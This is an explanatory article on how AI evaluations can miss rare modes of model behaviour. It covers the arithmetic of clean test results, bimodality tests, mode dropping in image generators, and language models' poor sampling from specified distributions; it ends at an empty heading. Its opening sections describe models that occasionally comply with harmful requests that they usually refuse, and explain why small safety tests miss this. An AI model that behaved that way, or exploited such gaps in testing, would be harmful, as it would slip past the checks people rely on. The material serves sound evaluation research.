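# Do AI evaluations underrepresent minority modes of model behaviour?

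## Modes of behaviour and how a test can miss one

Developers and outside testers judge a language model with a set of tests called an evaluation suite. They give the model prompts (the questions or requests a user might type), grade its answers and report a rate, such as the share of coding problems it solved or harmful requests it refused. The rate averages over behaviour that varies. The same model can refuse a request on one run and grant it on the next, even if the wording is identical. Sometimes the behaviour falls into separate clusters, one of them much smaller than the rest, and a test with too few prompts or runs can miss the small one.

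### Peaks, mixtures and tails

A distribution gives the possible outcomes and the probability of each. A mode is a peak in the distribution, a cluster of outcomes that are more common than those around it. If a quarter of a restaurant's diners arrive at about one o'clock, three quarters at about eight, and almost none in between, the distribution of arrival times is bimodal, meaning that it has two peaks (a unimodal distribution has one). Lunch is the minority mode, a cluster that holds a small share of the total probability. The average arrival time is about a quarter past six, when almost nobody arrives.

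Suppose a grader scores a chatbot's answers to one dangerous request from 0, a flat refusal, to 10, full instructions. If 95 answers in 100 score 0 or 1 and the other five score 8 or 9, compliance is a minority mode. But the scores might instead thin out steadily, with fewer 3s than 2s and fewer 7s than 6s. An 8 is then just as rare, and it sits in the tail of a single peak. A tester who keeps seeing 4s and 5s in that tail can guess that an 8 will turn up eventually, whereas a separate cluster gives no such warning because no answers score in between.

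Many bimodal distributions are mixtures, in which each outcome is drawn from one of several component distributions chosen at random, as the restaurant draws from a lunch crowd and a dinner crowd. But a mixture of two components can have a single peak. Textbooks long used the combined heights of men and women as their standard example of bimodality, and *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) showed that they are not bimodal. An equal mixture of two bell curves with the same standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) has two peaks only if the averages are more than two standard deviations apart. For young American men and women, that would take a difference of about 6.1 inches, and the actual difference is 5.2. Unequal mixtures need a larger gap, about 2.7 standard deviations for a 30/70 split with equal spreads. A small subgroup can therefore behave differently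 from the rest without producing a visible peak of its own.

A small spread doesn't rule out a second peak either. On the ten-point scale, a model that scores 0 on 99 answers in 100 and 10 on the remaining one has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Its answers have a second peak at the far end of the scale, even though the average and standard deviation suggest consistent behaviour. A larger spread doesn't prove that there are two peaks. Half the answers at 3 and half at 7 give an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, but so can a single broad hump centred on 5. A model can therefore have too little variance (the square of the standard deviation) without having lost a mode, or the right variance despite having lost one.

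### Where behaviour can split

A model can show more than one mode of behaviour across repeated answers to the same prompt. Language models pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each at a range of temperatures, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the answers did not all get the same label.

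An answer that flips shows variation, but is not by itself evidence of a minority mode. Larsen gives the counts for three unstable requests. One drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 compliances, another drew 3, 9 and 8, and the third drew 2, 11 and 7. Each has one peak rather than two along the scale from refusal to compliance, though three labels make a coarse scale and finer scores might well separate the answers into clusters. Some of the flips also come from the grading. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with a flip was 32% under one grading model and 27.3% under another.

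A model can also be reliable on most prompts and unreliable on a few. In Larsen's data, 89% of the requests for copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed), against 22% of the requests about hacking. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) allows a rough check on how unevenly such failures are spread across prompts. Four models answered about 225 safety prompts three times each at temperature zero, and the worst model failed on 31.9% of its answers. If every prompt had carried that same risk independently on each run, about 32% of the prompts would have had no failures in three runs (0.681 × 0.681 × 0.681). In fact roughly two thirds had none, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of the prompts. This is partly because temperature zero makes the three answers to a prompt nearly identical.

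Finally, randomness in training can produce different modes of behaviour. A training run begins from random numbers, and a seed is the number that fixes those random choices. (The "seeds" in Larsen's title instead fix the random choices a finished model makes while answering.) Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a small language model from the Qwen family, replaced part of its final layers with random values under 80 different seeds, and trained all 80 copies on the same mixture of news text and multiple-choice exam questions. At one setting of that mixture, the copies' exam scores formed two clusters. Some copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The distribution of training loss, the error measure that developers watch while a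 model learns, had a single smooth peak across the 80 copies. A developer who trained only one copy would have seen one of the two outcomes and had no reason to suspect the other.

### Three questions to keep apart

A model underproduces a mode when that mode is rarer in its outputs than in its target distribution, which is whatever the model is supposed to reproduce: its training data, a specified probability distribution, such as a fair coin's, or the opinions of a human population. Researchers call it mode dropping when one mode of the target is completely or almost completely absent from the outputs, and mode collapse when the outputs concentrate on one or a few of the outcomes the model should produce. Both are faults only relative to a target. For example, developers don't want a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent as often as people would, so safety training tries to remove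 that mode.

Whether a test undersamples a mode that the model has depends on how many prompts the tester uses, how many times they run each one, and which prompt distribution (the population of inputs from which the test prompts come) they draw on. A test can therefore be misleading even if the model matches its target perfectly. If the model has lost a mode, no amount of sampling will reveal it, so a test that doesn't find a behaviour can mean either that the behaviour is gone or that the test was too small.

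Developers increasingly use language models to write test prompts. If the writing model leaves out unusual requests, the test suite will too, and the model under test will never be tested on the inputs where its minority behaviour appears. The fault may therefore lie in a different model from the one being tested.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose a behaviour appears with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of missing it in one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of missing it in all n trials is (1 − p)^n. If the behaviour appears in 1% of trials on average, the chance of missing it in 100 trials is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

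The same formula also gives an upper bound on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared in a test. Setting the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n, to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n for small p. So 300 clean trials bound the rate at about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce a clean run of that length less than one time in twenty. Medicine has used this rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero deaths from keyhole operations, and advised using it for series of more than 30 patients. Ruling out a behaviour that appears once in a million answers with the same confidence takes about three million clean trials, so researchers estimate such rates by methods other than plain counting.

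All of this rests on the word "independent", and repeated runs of the same few prompts are not independent draws from everything users might ask. Imagine two models. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Model B fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others. Both fail on 1% of answers overall. A tester has a budget of 100 answers and picks the prompts at random:

| How the tester spends 100 answers | Chance that model A shows no failure | Chance that model B shows no failure |
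|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 run each | 37% | 37% |
| 50 prompts, 2 runs each | 37% | 47% |
| 10 prompts, 10 runs each | 37% | 82% |
| 1 prompt, 100 runs | 37% | 98% |

For model A, it makes no difference how the test is split between prompts and runs. For model B, the result depends almost entirely on whether the sample includes one of its bad prompts, and ten random prompts miss them all with probability 0.98^10, or 82%. Extra runs on those ten prompts barely help. A tester could run each of them 30 times, get 300 clean answers and report 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, even though model B would produce that result 82% of the time. Ten clean prompts support only the much weaker claim that the share of prompts on which the model often fails is probably below 26%.

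Model B has a minority mode across prompts. A histogram of its failure rates by prompt would have a tall peak at zero and a tiny one at 50%, while model A's would have a single peak at 1%. Once a prompt has produced a failure, the way to tell the models apart is to run that prompt again. Ten more runs have a 99.9% chance of producing another failure from model B, but only a 10% chance from model A. Repetition also changes what a tester can sensibly report, because the rate per answer differs from the chance of at least one success or failure in several attempts. Broadwater writes that estimated failure probabilities rise as runs accumulate and then level off. The share of prompts with at least one recorded failure does rise with more runs, but the average failure rate should not, since over many prompts one run each gives the same expected rate as fifty.

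Researchers now study how to divide a fixed evaluation budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examines MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and attributes about 80% of the variance in scores to differences between questions. Adding new questions therefore improves precision more than repeating old ones. Once the questions run out, rewording them helps. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divide the budget between tasks and repeated runs and use the disagreement between runs of the same task to bound the error. On a coding benchmark, with 1,100 answers for each model configuration, their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%. But both papers aim at a precise average. Models A and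 B have the same average, so a tester who knew it to three decimal places still couldn't tell from it which model was being tested.

### Looking for a second peak

Most published results are given as an average with an error bar, which cannot reveal a second peak because many different distributions share the same average and bar. Often the bar does not describe the spread of the data either. *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs* (Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 703 physiology papers and found bar graphs in 85.6% of them and histograms in 8%. Most of the bar graphs showed the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. It measures how accurately the researchers know the average. Suppose that 80 training runs produce 40 models that score 0% and 40 that score 100%. The average is 50% with a standard error of under 6 points, although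 no model scored anywhere near 50%. More runs would shrink the standard error without revealing the two groups.

A histogram counts how many results fall into each interval of the scale, so it shows the shape of their distribution. *When One Shape Does Not Fit All*, a commentary on graphs in psychology, gives an example of two experimental conditions with practically equal averages and standard errors. A box plot, which draws the median and quartiles, shows only that one condition varies more than the other, while a histogram shows that one of them has two peaks.

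A histogram of a small sample can also show two modes when the underlying distribution has only one. Schilling and colleagues reproduce a 1914 photograph in which 175 students stand in rows by height and form two clear humps, although all of them were men. They also cite an exercise that drew twelve samples of 50 values from one bell curve, in which about eight of the twelve histograms could pass for bimodal.

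Formal tests ask whether the second hump is more than chance would produce. The best known is the dip test of Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It starts from the cumulative curve F(x), the share of the sample at or below each value x. With one peak, this curve steepens up to the peak and flattens after it; with two, it steepens, flattens and steepens again. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the sample's curve and the single-peaked curve that fits it best:

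dip = min over all unimodal G of ( max over x of |F(x) − G(x)| )

A large dip means that no single-peaked distribution comes close to the data. The test judges whether a dip is large by comparing it with the dips of samples from a flat distribution, which in large samples is the single-peaked shape hardest to tell from a two-peaked one. The threshold for a large dip depends on the sample size, and *Z-Dip* (2025) proposes a standardised version of the test with one threshold for all sizes. Zhao and colleagues applied the original test to their 80 retrained models and found a probability below 0.001 that a single-peaked distribution would give a dip that large. They ran it on a continuous measure, the probability the models gave to the correct answers, so the two clusters are not a by-product of marking each answer right or wrong.

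The alternative is to fit the data twice, once with a single bell curve and once with a mixture of two, and check whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters (five numbers instead of two). *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) compares this method with the dip test and with a coefficient computed from the skew and the tails of the data. The methods test for slightly different things. With enough data, a two-component fit would separate men from women in the height figures, while the dip test would correctly find one peak.

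None of these methods works well for a very small cluster. If a minority mode holds 1% of the probability, moving that 1% into the main peak gives a single-peaked curve that differs from the original by at most 0.01 at any point, so the true dip is at most 0.01. Dips that arise by chance shrink only with the square root of the sample size, and with a few hundred answers the threshold for a significant dip is still well above 0.01. A tester looking for a 1% failure has to find individual failures and read them.

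## Image generators that drop modes

An image generator's target distribution is the population of images that its training photographs came from. If one in a hundred of those images shows a rooster, about one in a hundred of the generator's images should too. Many generators fall short of this, by an amount that depends partly on their design.

### One function from noise to image

Variational autoencoders (2013) and generative adversarial networks (GANs, 2014) were two of the most popular image generator designs of the 2010s. Once trained, both draw a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve, and a neural network g turns the list into an image in a single pass. They differ in how they train g. In a GAN, a second network learns to tell g's images from real photographs, and g learns to make that harder. A variational autoencoder compresses each real image into a list of numbers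 that roughly follows a bell curve, and g learns to rebuild the image from the list.

In theory, a large enough GAN with enough data learns its target exactly. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, tested whether this happens in practice by using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday. More generally, a random sample from N equally likely items probably contains a repeat once its size reaches roughly the square root of N. They generated batches of celebrity faces, used software to find the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and inspected those pairs for near-duplicates. With a standard GAN, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. That suggests the model could make at most about 160,000 (400²) different faces, fewer than the 200,000 or so photographs in its training set. With a second GAN, which made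 small pictures of ten kinds of object, finding a duplicate took batches of 500 for aeroplanes but only 50 for cars.

The test, presented at a conference in 2018, estimates how many different images a model makes but doesn't identify which ones are missing. It also assumes that the images are about equally likely. If a single image came up 10% of the time, a batch of 20 would probably contain duplicates, however varied the rest were. A GAN that generated bedrooms had a similar problem. The same pattern of noise appeared in 43 of 900 images, a cluster of about 5% that the target distribution doesn't have.

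One reason GANs lose modes is that the generator g is continuous, so similar noise gives similar images. Suppose the target consists of handwritten threes and sevens with nothing in between. To produce both, g must map some noise to threes and some to sevens, and along any path between the two kinds of noise it passes through images that are neither. It can make those images rare only by changing very fast where the noise crosses from one kind to the other. The Lipschitz constant of g is its maximum rate of change, defined as the largest ratio of the distance between two outputs to the distance between their inputs.

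Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out how large this constant must be. Take a target made of two bell curves, each with standard deviation s, whose centres lie a distance D apart and whose weights are L and 1 − L. Any g that reproduces it exactly satisfies

Lip(g) ≥ s · exp[ D²/(8s²) − (Φ⁻¹(L))²/2 ]

where Φ⁻¹(L) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share L of the probability below it.

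In one dimension, the formula follows from matching probabilities. Where g crosses the middle of the gap, its slope must equal the noise density divided by the target density. With s = 1 and D = 8, the target density there is 0.000134. If the modes are equally likely, g crosses at the centre of the noise, where the noise density is 0.399, so the slope must be about 2,980. If one mode holds 1% of the probability, g crosses in the tail of the noise, at −2.33, where the noise density is 0.0267, so the slope need only be about 199.

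A rare mode is therefore easier to reproduce than a common one at the same distance, and the difficulty comes from the distance between modes. Moving two equal modes from 8 to 10 standard deviations apart raises the requirement from 2,980 to about 268,000. But the bound applies to an exact copy, and rarity matters when a model falls short of one. A model that drops a 1% mode but gets the rest right is wrong about only 1% of the distribution, and some training methods barely penalise that error.

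Salmona and colleagues then trained both designs on 50,000 numbers drawn from two equal bell curves. With the centres 20 standard deviations apart, a network needs a Lipschitz constant of about 5 × 10²¹ to reproduce the distribution exactly, and neither network came close. The variational autoencoder produced both modes but also many values in between. The GAN produced fewer values in between but missed parts of the target distribution. Developers often cap the Lipschitz constant to keep GAN training stable, but with a cap of 1 the GAN produced only one mode. With caps of around 5, 15 and 25 it produced both, but training became more prone to collapse as the cap rose.

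### Many small steps

By 2021, diffusion models had reached the best results on standard image benchmarks. They start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time, running the same network at every step. The stretching compounds, so a hundred steps that each stretch by 8.3% multiply to a factor of about 2,900, and the whole process can be very steep even though the network is not. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model reproduced both bell curves with a fairly small Lipschitz constant in its network, but they left open which features of the design are responsible.

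The same experiments found that diffusion models can get the sizes of the modes wrong. A model trained on noisy copies of one handwritten 3 and one handwritten 7, in equal numbers, separated the two digits cleanly but did not produce them equally often. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, 2026) explains when this happens. A diffusion network learns the score, which is the direction in which the probability density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. When two modes are far apart, the score near each peak is almost the same whether that peak holds 50% of the probability or 80%. Adding noise spreads the modes until they overlap, and the score then depends on their weights. Because training covers many noise levels, the network can still learn the proportions, and for mixtures of bell curves Dennehy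 and colleagues proved that a small training error implies a small error in the weights. But with a poorly chosen noise schedule, training is less sensitive to the weights, and the model can produce one mode too often and another too rarely.

A distribution is also harder to fit when it has many modes. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) tested diffusion models on grids of 9, 121, 400 and 900 bell curves, and the fit worsened as the grid grew. It did not worsen for models that were also given a label for which curve to draw from.

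Telling a model what to draw can also reduce variety. In classifier guidance, a separate classifier steers each step towards the requested class y, so that an image x appears in proportion to p(x|y) · p(y|x)^s, where s is the strength of the guidance. Suppose the classifier gives a typical spaniel a 90% chance of being a spaniel and an unusual one 30%. At s = 1 the unusual spaniel becomes three times rarer relative to the typical one, and at s = 4 it becomes 81 times rarer. Reward-based training has a similar effect on language models. Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, reversed the direction of the classifier's guidance and added a second term to keep the images realistic. At low resolution, their samples covered more of the real images at about the same overall quality. A review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping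 in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), concludes that architecture alone doesn't guarantee that a model represents subgroups faithfully, because the training data, the guidance and the sampling procedure also matter.

Single-pass generators have become competitive again. In *Generative Modeling via Drifting*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network so that each output is pulled towards real images and pushed away from the network's other outputs. On a toy target with two peaks, the outputs spread to both peaks even when they all started in one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the model reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 1.54, the best among single-pass generators and close to good diffusion models. The Lipschitz bound still applies, but the network also receives a class label, and changing the label can switch the output from a rooster to a truck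 without passing through anything in between, so only the separation between modes within a class matters for the bound. FID is weak evidence that rare modes survived, because it compares only the averages and covariances of image features, which can match even if a mode is missing.

### Less varied than real photographs

Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, compared generated images with real ones on two diversity scores, Vendi and RKE (Rényi kernel entropy). Both start from a similarity k between every pair of images, equal to 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. For n images, the similarities divided by n form a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they act like the shares of distinct kinds of image in the sample. The scores are

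Vendi = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

RKE = 1 / (average of k² over all pairs, including each image with itself)

Each score roughly counts the different kinds of image in a set. A set of identical images scores 1, a set split equally between two unrelated kinds scores 2, and a set of n images with nothing in common scores n.

| Image collection | Vendi, real images | Vendi, highest model | RKE, real images | RKE, highest model |
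|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects and animals) | 2,534 | 2,280 (diffusion) | 36.8 | 34.1 (diffusion) |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 (GAN) | 14.5 | 10.8 (GAN) |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 (diffusion) | 11.6 | 10.2 (diffusion) |

Every model in these comparisons scored below the real images, some by a lot. An older GAN reached a Vendi score of 1,655 on ImageNet, and a variational autoencoder reached 153 on faces. When Farnia and colleagues switched to other networks for measuring similarity, the real images still scored at least as high as every model.

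Their explanation is partly statistical. A finite sample tends to be less varied than the population it came from because it misses rare items, just as a short test can miss a rare behaviour. Farnia and colleagues prove a version of this for Vendi, showing that its expected logarithm never falls as the sample grows. Leaving out each image in turn from a set of n + 1 gives n + 1 smaller sets, and the feature statistics behind their scores average to those of the full set. The logarithm of Vendi is an entropy, and the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies, so the logarithm of the full set's score is at least as high as the average for the smaller sets. A model that copied its training set perfectly would therefore have the same shortfall in diversity as the training set.

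The Vendi score, a measure of diversity, was 2,203 for images from a GAN trained on all of ImageNet, 1,432 when it was retrained on half and 255 on a tenth. For a diffusion model that generates faces, the score fell from 295 with the full training set to 261 with half and 170 with a quarter.

Training on fewer images reduced diversity, but the images missing from the smaller training set can't fully explain the loss. The exact Vendi score is impractical to compute for more than about 20,000 images, and 20,000 images picked from a random tenth of ImageNet are about as varied as 20,000 picked from all of it. A model that had memorised its 100,000 training images and returned them at random would therefore have scored close to the real data. The actual model scored 255, so most of the loss must have arisen in training. Farnia and colleagues note that even models overfitted to small sets did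 not reproduce them well enough to recover their diversity.

A low Vendi or RKE score does not show that a minority mode is missing. If a model generates ten breeds of dog in ten poses each, with all 100 combinations equally common and counted as entirely different, its Vendi score is 100. The score falls to 50 whether the model loses five breeds or keeps every breed and loses five poses. Losing a rare mode hardly changes the score. Two unrelated kinds of image in proportions of 99 to 1 have a Vendi score of 1.06 and an RKE of 1.02, and losing the rare kind lowers both to 1.

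The Vendi score can rise even when a mode disappears. Three unrelated kinds of image in proportions of 90, 9 and 1 score 1.43, while a model that makes the first two equally often and never makes the third scores 2. Farnia and colleagues reweighted a fixed set of generated faces to increase diversity, and the Vendi score rose from 194 to 237 without adding any new ones.

### Looking for the missing images

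Recall and coverage compare generated images with real ones directly, so they are better suited to finding a lost mode. Both represent each image as a point in a feature space. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball around a generated image, where each ball reaches that image's k-th nearest generated neighbour and k is a small number such as 5. Coverage is the share of balls around real images that contain at least one generated image, where each ball reaches the k-th nearest real neighbour.

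Recall and coverage can give different results. When Farnia and colleagues cut the GAN's training set to a tenth of its size, recall fell from 0.74 to 0.42, but coverage fell only from 0.96 to 0.93.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, found a case in which recall rises when it should fall. They compared 500 brain scans from a diffusion model with 500 real scans, then removed the generated scans in stages until 80% were gone. Coverage fell from 0.384 to 0.152, as it should when fewer generated scans are left to land in the balls around the real scans. Recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308 because the remaining generated scans were farther from their neighbours, so their balls grew and took in more real scans. The same happened with features from all twelve layers of the network they used.

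They call this procedure mode dropping, but they removed scans in random order rather than one cluster at a time. Random removal shrinks the sample without changing the distribution, so an ideal measure of the distribution would have stayed the same. The experiment shows that recall can be higher for a smaller sample, but not that coverage would detect the loss of a particular mode.

Coverage may well fail to detect that a model has dropped a small mode. Among 500 real images, a 1% mode contributes about five. Each of those has only four neighbours in its own mode, so with k = 5 its ball extends to another mode, and images generated there may fall inside the ball. The small mode then counts as covered even if the model never produces it.

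In the same paper, the diffusion model's images covered only 38% of the real scans, even though the model had trained on those scans and its images were hard to distinguish from them by eye. A separate set of real scans from other patients covered 97%.

Another weakness of coverage is that one generated image can fill many balls. *CADMA* (2026) fixes this by pairing real and generated images one to one. The generated image in each pair must lie in the real image's ball, and an algorithm finds the largest possible number of pairs. The new coverage score is the share of real images that have a partner. The "mode dropping" score is the share that ordinary coverage counts but that have no partner, and the "mode collapse" score is based on the surplus of generated images inside the balls.

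Suppose that 100 real images split equally between modes A and B, and that each ball takes in the whole of its own mode and nothing else:

| Generated images in A and B | Ordinary coverage | One-to-one coverage | "Dropping" score | "Collapse" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99 and 1 | 100% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 and 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Ordinary coverage gives a perfect score to a model that has almost lost mode B, while the one-to-one score falls by half. The "dropping" score looks odd in the last row because *CADMA* uses the term for modes that a model produces too rarely. When a mode vanishes completely, which is the usual meaning of mode dropping, both coverage scores fall and the "dropping" score stays at zero.

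Unlike the brain-scan experiment, the tests in *CADMA* thin out chosen modes. One starts with real photographs in ten equal classes and gradually replaces nine of them with more images from the tenth, so the correct score falls linearly from 1 to 0.1. Across this and three similar tests, the one-to-one score was off by an average of 0.027, ordinary coverage by 0.209 and recall by 0.213. A rival method, ClippedCoverage, came close at 0.035. All these scores depend on the network that supplies the features, and *CADMA* has been tested mainly on images.

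The pairing also shows which real images have no counterpart, so a researcher can look at them. In a test on 25,000 pictures from a GAN trained on the same ten classes, it showed that the GAN had produced too many red cars, too few ostrich-like birds, and no roosters or old-fashioned aircraft.

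## Language models asked to draw from a known distribution

Researchers know an image generator's target distribution only through a sample of photographs. A language model allows a cleaner test because the tester can specify the target in the prompt, for example a normal distribution (the standard bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A formula gives the correct probability of every answer, and a random number generator can supply as many samples from the target as the tester needs for comparison.

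The basic design of a language model allows it to pass this test. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that gave "1" a 70% chance and "0" a 30% chance would exactly match a coin weighted 70/30. Replacing "0" with "900" would make the task no harder, whereas a GAN has to stretch its noise to reach two distant modes.

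### Two distances and a score

Like the dip test, the usual measures compare two cumulative curves, here F for the model's answers and G for the target distribution.

KS distance = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Wasserstein distance = total area between F and G

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest vertical gap between the curves and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large between two samples from the same distribution. The model fails if this probability, the p-value, is very small. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

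A model that loses a mode can score better than one that keeps it on the KS distance, but worse on the Wasserstein distance. Suppose a model should answer 0 with probability 90% and 100 with probability 10%. A model that always answers 0 has lost the minority mode, and it has a KS distance of 0.1 and a Wasserstein distance of 10. A model that keeps both modes but answers 1 instead of 0 has a distance of 0.9 on both measures.

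*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) turns the KS test into a score called KS@N. A model answers each task N times in separate conversations, and KS@N is the share of tasks on which the test does not reject its answers. The test compares the answers with 10,000 values from the true distribution and rejects them only if the p-value is below 0.0001. This threshold is so lenient that, with N = 100, a model fails a task only if the largest gap exceeds about 0.22. The model that always answers 0 in the example would therefore pass, and KS@100 almost never detects the loss of a mode that holds 10% of the probability.

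### Few passes on any kind of target

UnpredictaBench has 448 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of them, based on 40 distributions listed on Wikipedia, and a human annotator wrote the other 50. Some tasks name the distribution. Others describe a situation or show a short program with random output, and the model gives one possible result. In one, an engineer inspects six components, each with its own chance of failing, and the model gives a possible count of failures. The human-written tasks include shuffling short lists and guessing which of three servers replies first.

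Even with the lenient threshold, no model passed 40% of the tasks at 100 answers each. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super passed 32.6%, GPT-4o 23.9%, GPT-5.4 15.2% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 4.7%, while an ordinary random number generator passed 100%. Small samples hid most of the problem. Claude passed 97.8% of the tasks with two answers each and 33.8% with twenty.

Some changes to the procedure raised scores. On the text and code tasks, Nemotron's score rose from 5.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 39.6% at 1.2. Asking it for ten numbers at a time instead of one raised its score to 52%. Letting models reason before answering added between one and four points for three of the four models tested. The fourth, Qwen3.5-35B, passed 17% of tasks with 20 answers per task, but the numbers in its reasoning passed 47%, so its reasoning included a wider range of values than its final answers.

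### One-part and two-part targets

Eighty of the tasks are labelled "multimodal", so they should directly test whether models favour a single peak. GPT-5.4 did much worse on these tasks than on the 318 labelled "unimodal", while Nemotron-3 Super and GPT-4o did better. The average score across all 23 models compared was 10.3% on multimodal tasks and 12.3% on unimodal ones. Only five models did better on the multimodal tasks at 100 answers each, but ten did at 50.

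The comparison also mixes two differences. All 80 multimodal tasks are text questions, whereas about half of the unimodal ones are code, and some models are much better at one than the other. Abaskohi and colleagues also report scores by category, so simple subtraction gives the pass rate on unimodal text tasks alone. (Two of their tables disagree about which column is text and which is code, but only one reading gives whole numbers of tasks.)

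| Model | Multimodal (80 text tasks) | Unimodal (318 text and code tasks) | Unimodal, text only (158 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Super | 42.5% | 33.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.8% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.5% | 18.9% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 6.3% | 7.6% |

For Nemotron and DeepSeek, most of the difference disappears. GPT-5.4's difference shrinks from 11 points to less than 5, and a gap that small could easily arise by chance with 80 tasks. GPT-4o still does better on the multimodal tasks, and Claude still does worse. The comparison still isn't fully matched, because half of the remaining text tasks require the model to work out which distribution they describe.

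Abaskohi and colleagues suggest that the strongest models find mixtures easier because mixtures are more spread out, so a model with varied answers can pass without covering the modes perfectly. A permitted gap of 0.22 does leave plenty of room for imperfect coverage, but width by itself can't help, because stretching the scale moves the answers and the target together and leaves the KS distance unchanged. The two models in question, Nemotron and GPT-4o, also scored slightly lower on the spread-out version of the benchmark's tasks than on the concentrated version (34.5% against 36.4% for Nemotron, and 25.0% against 27.3% for GPT-4o).

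Claude's results have a simpler explanation. In several of the published histograms, nearly all its answers are the same number. A model that repeats one number can pass only if neither side of that number holds more than about 22% of the target's probability. Few spread-out targets meet that condition, whether they have one peak or two, and Claude scored 0.5% on them, compared with 9.6% on concentrated targets.

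The labels are also unreliable. The published example of a multimodal task mixes two exponential distributions, which both peak at zero, so the mixture has only one peak. The instructions for writing these tasks also allowed sums, and the sum of two independent normal variables is itself normal, with one peak. The unimodal group includes the arcsine distribution, which has a peak at each end of its range. The average model passed 10.4% of the tasks based on the arcsine distribution and 13.0% of those based on the normal distribution, so the second peak seems to have made little difference.

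### One long list or a thousand requests

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models on 15 distributions, both by asking for 1,000 values in a single reply and by making 1,000 separate requests for one value each. A model passed if the p-value exceeded 0.01, a much stricter threshold than UnpredictaBench's.

When models gave their numbers in a single list, the median model passed on one of 15 distributions, and the best, GPT-4o, passed on six. When each number was requested separately, ten of the eleven models passed on none. Six models passed on the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 with a list, but none did with separate requests. On the standard normal distribution, the separate answers from Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B had Wasserstein distances of 0.83 and 0.82 from the target, close to the distance of about 0.80 that a model would get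 by answering 0 every time.

The audit's closest test of a minority mode is a weighted coin that should give 1 with probability 70% and 0 otherwise, since none of its continuous targets has two peaks. For a coin, the Wasserstein distance is the error in the share of 1s, so a model that never answered 0 would score about 0.30. When each answer came from a separate request, eight of the eleven models scored between 0.27 and 0.32. They almost certainly answered 1 nearly every time, when 300 of the 1,000 answers should have been 0. When the same eight models gave all their answers in a single list, they were off by no more than 0.16. Llama 4 Scout, at 0.02, was the only model to pass in separate requests, and the coin was the only distribution it passed.

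Asking for a list helps because the model can balance each new value against those it has already written, but this means the values are not independent. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a list of random digits and found a pattern that repeated every ten values. Such a list can have exactly the right histogram without being random. They also found that the first value of each list did not follow the target distribution across repeated runs, so the model's accuracy over a whole list does not help users who each ask for one value.

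Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026), in *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, tried a compromise between requesting values separately and requesting a list. They kept 16 values and repeatedly asked the model to redraw one of them given the other 15. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B (the model before its training as an assistant), this gave a better histogram than separate requests and less dependence between values than a list. The assistant version's own biases carried over into the redrawn values.

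### Supplying the randomness from outside

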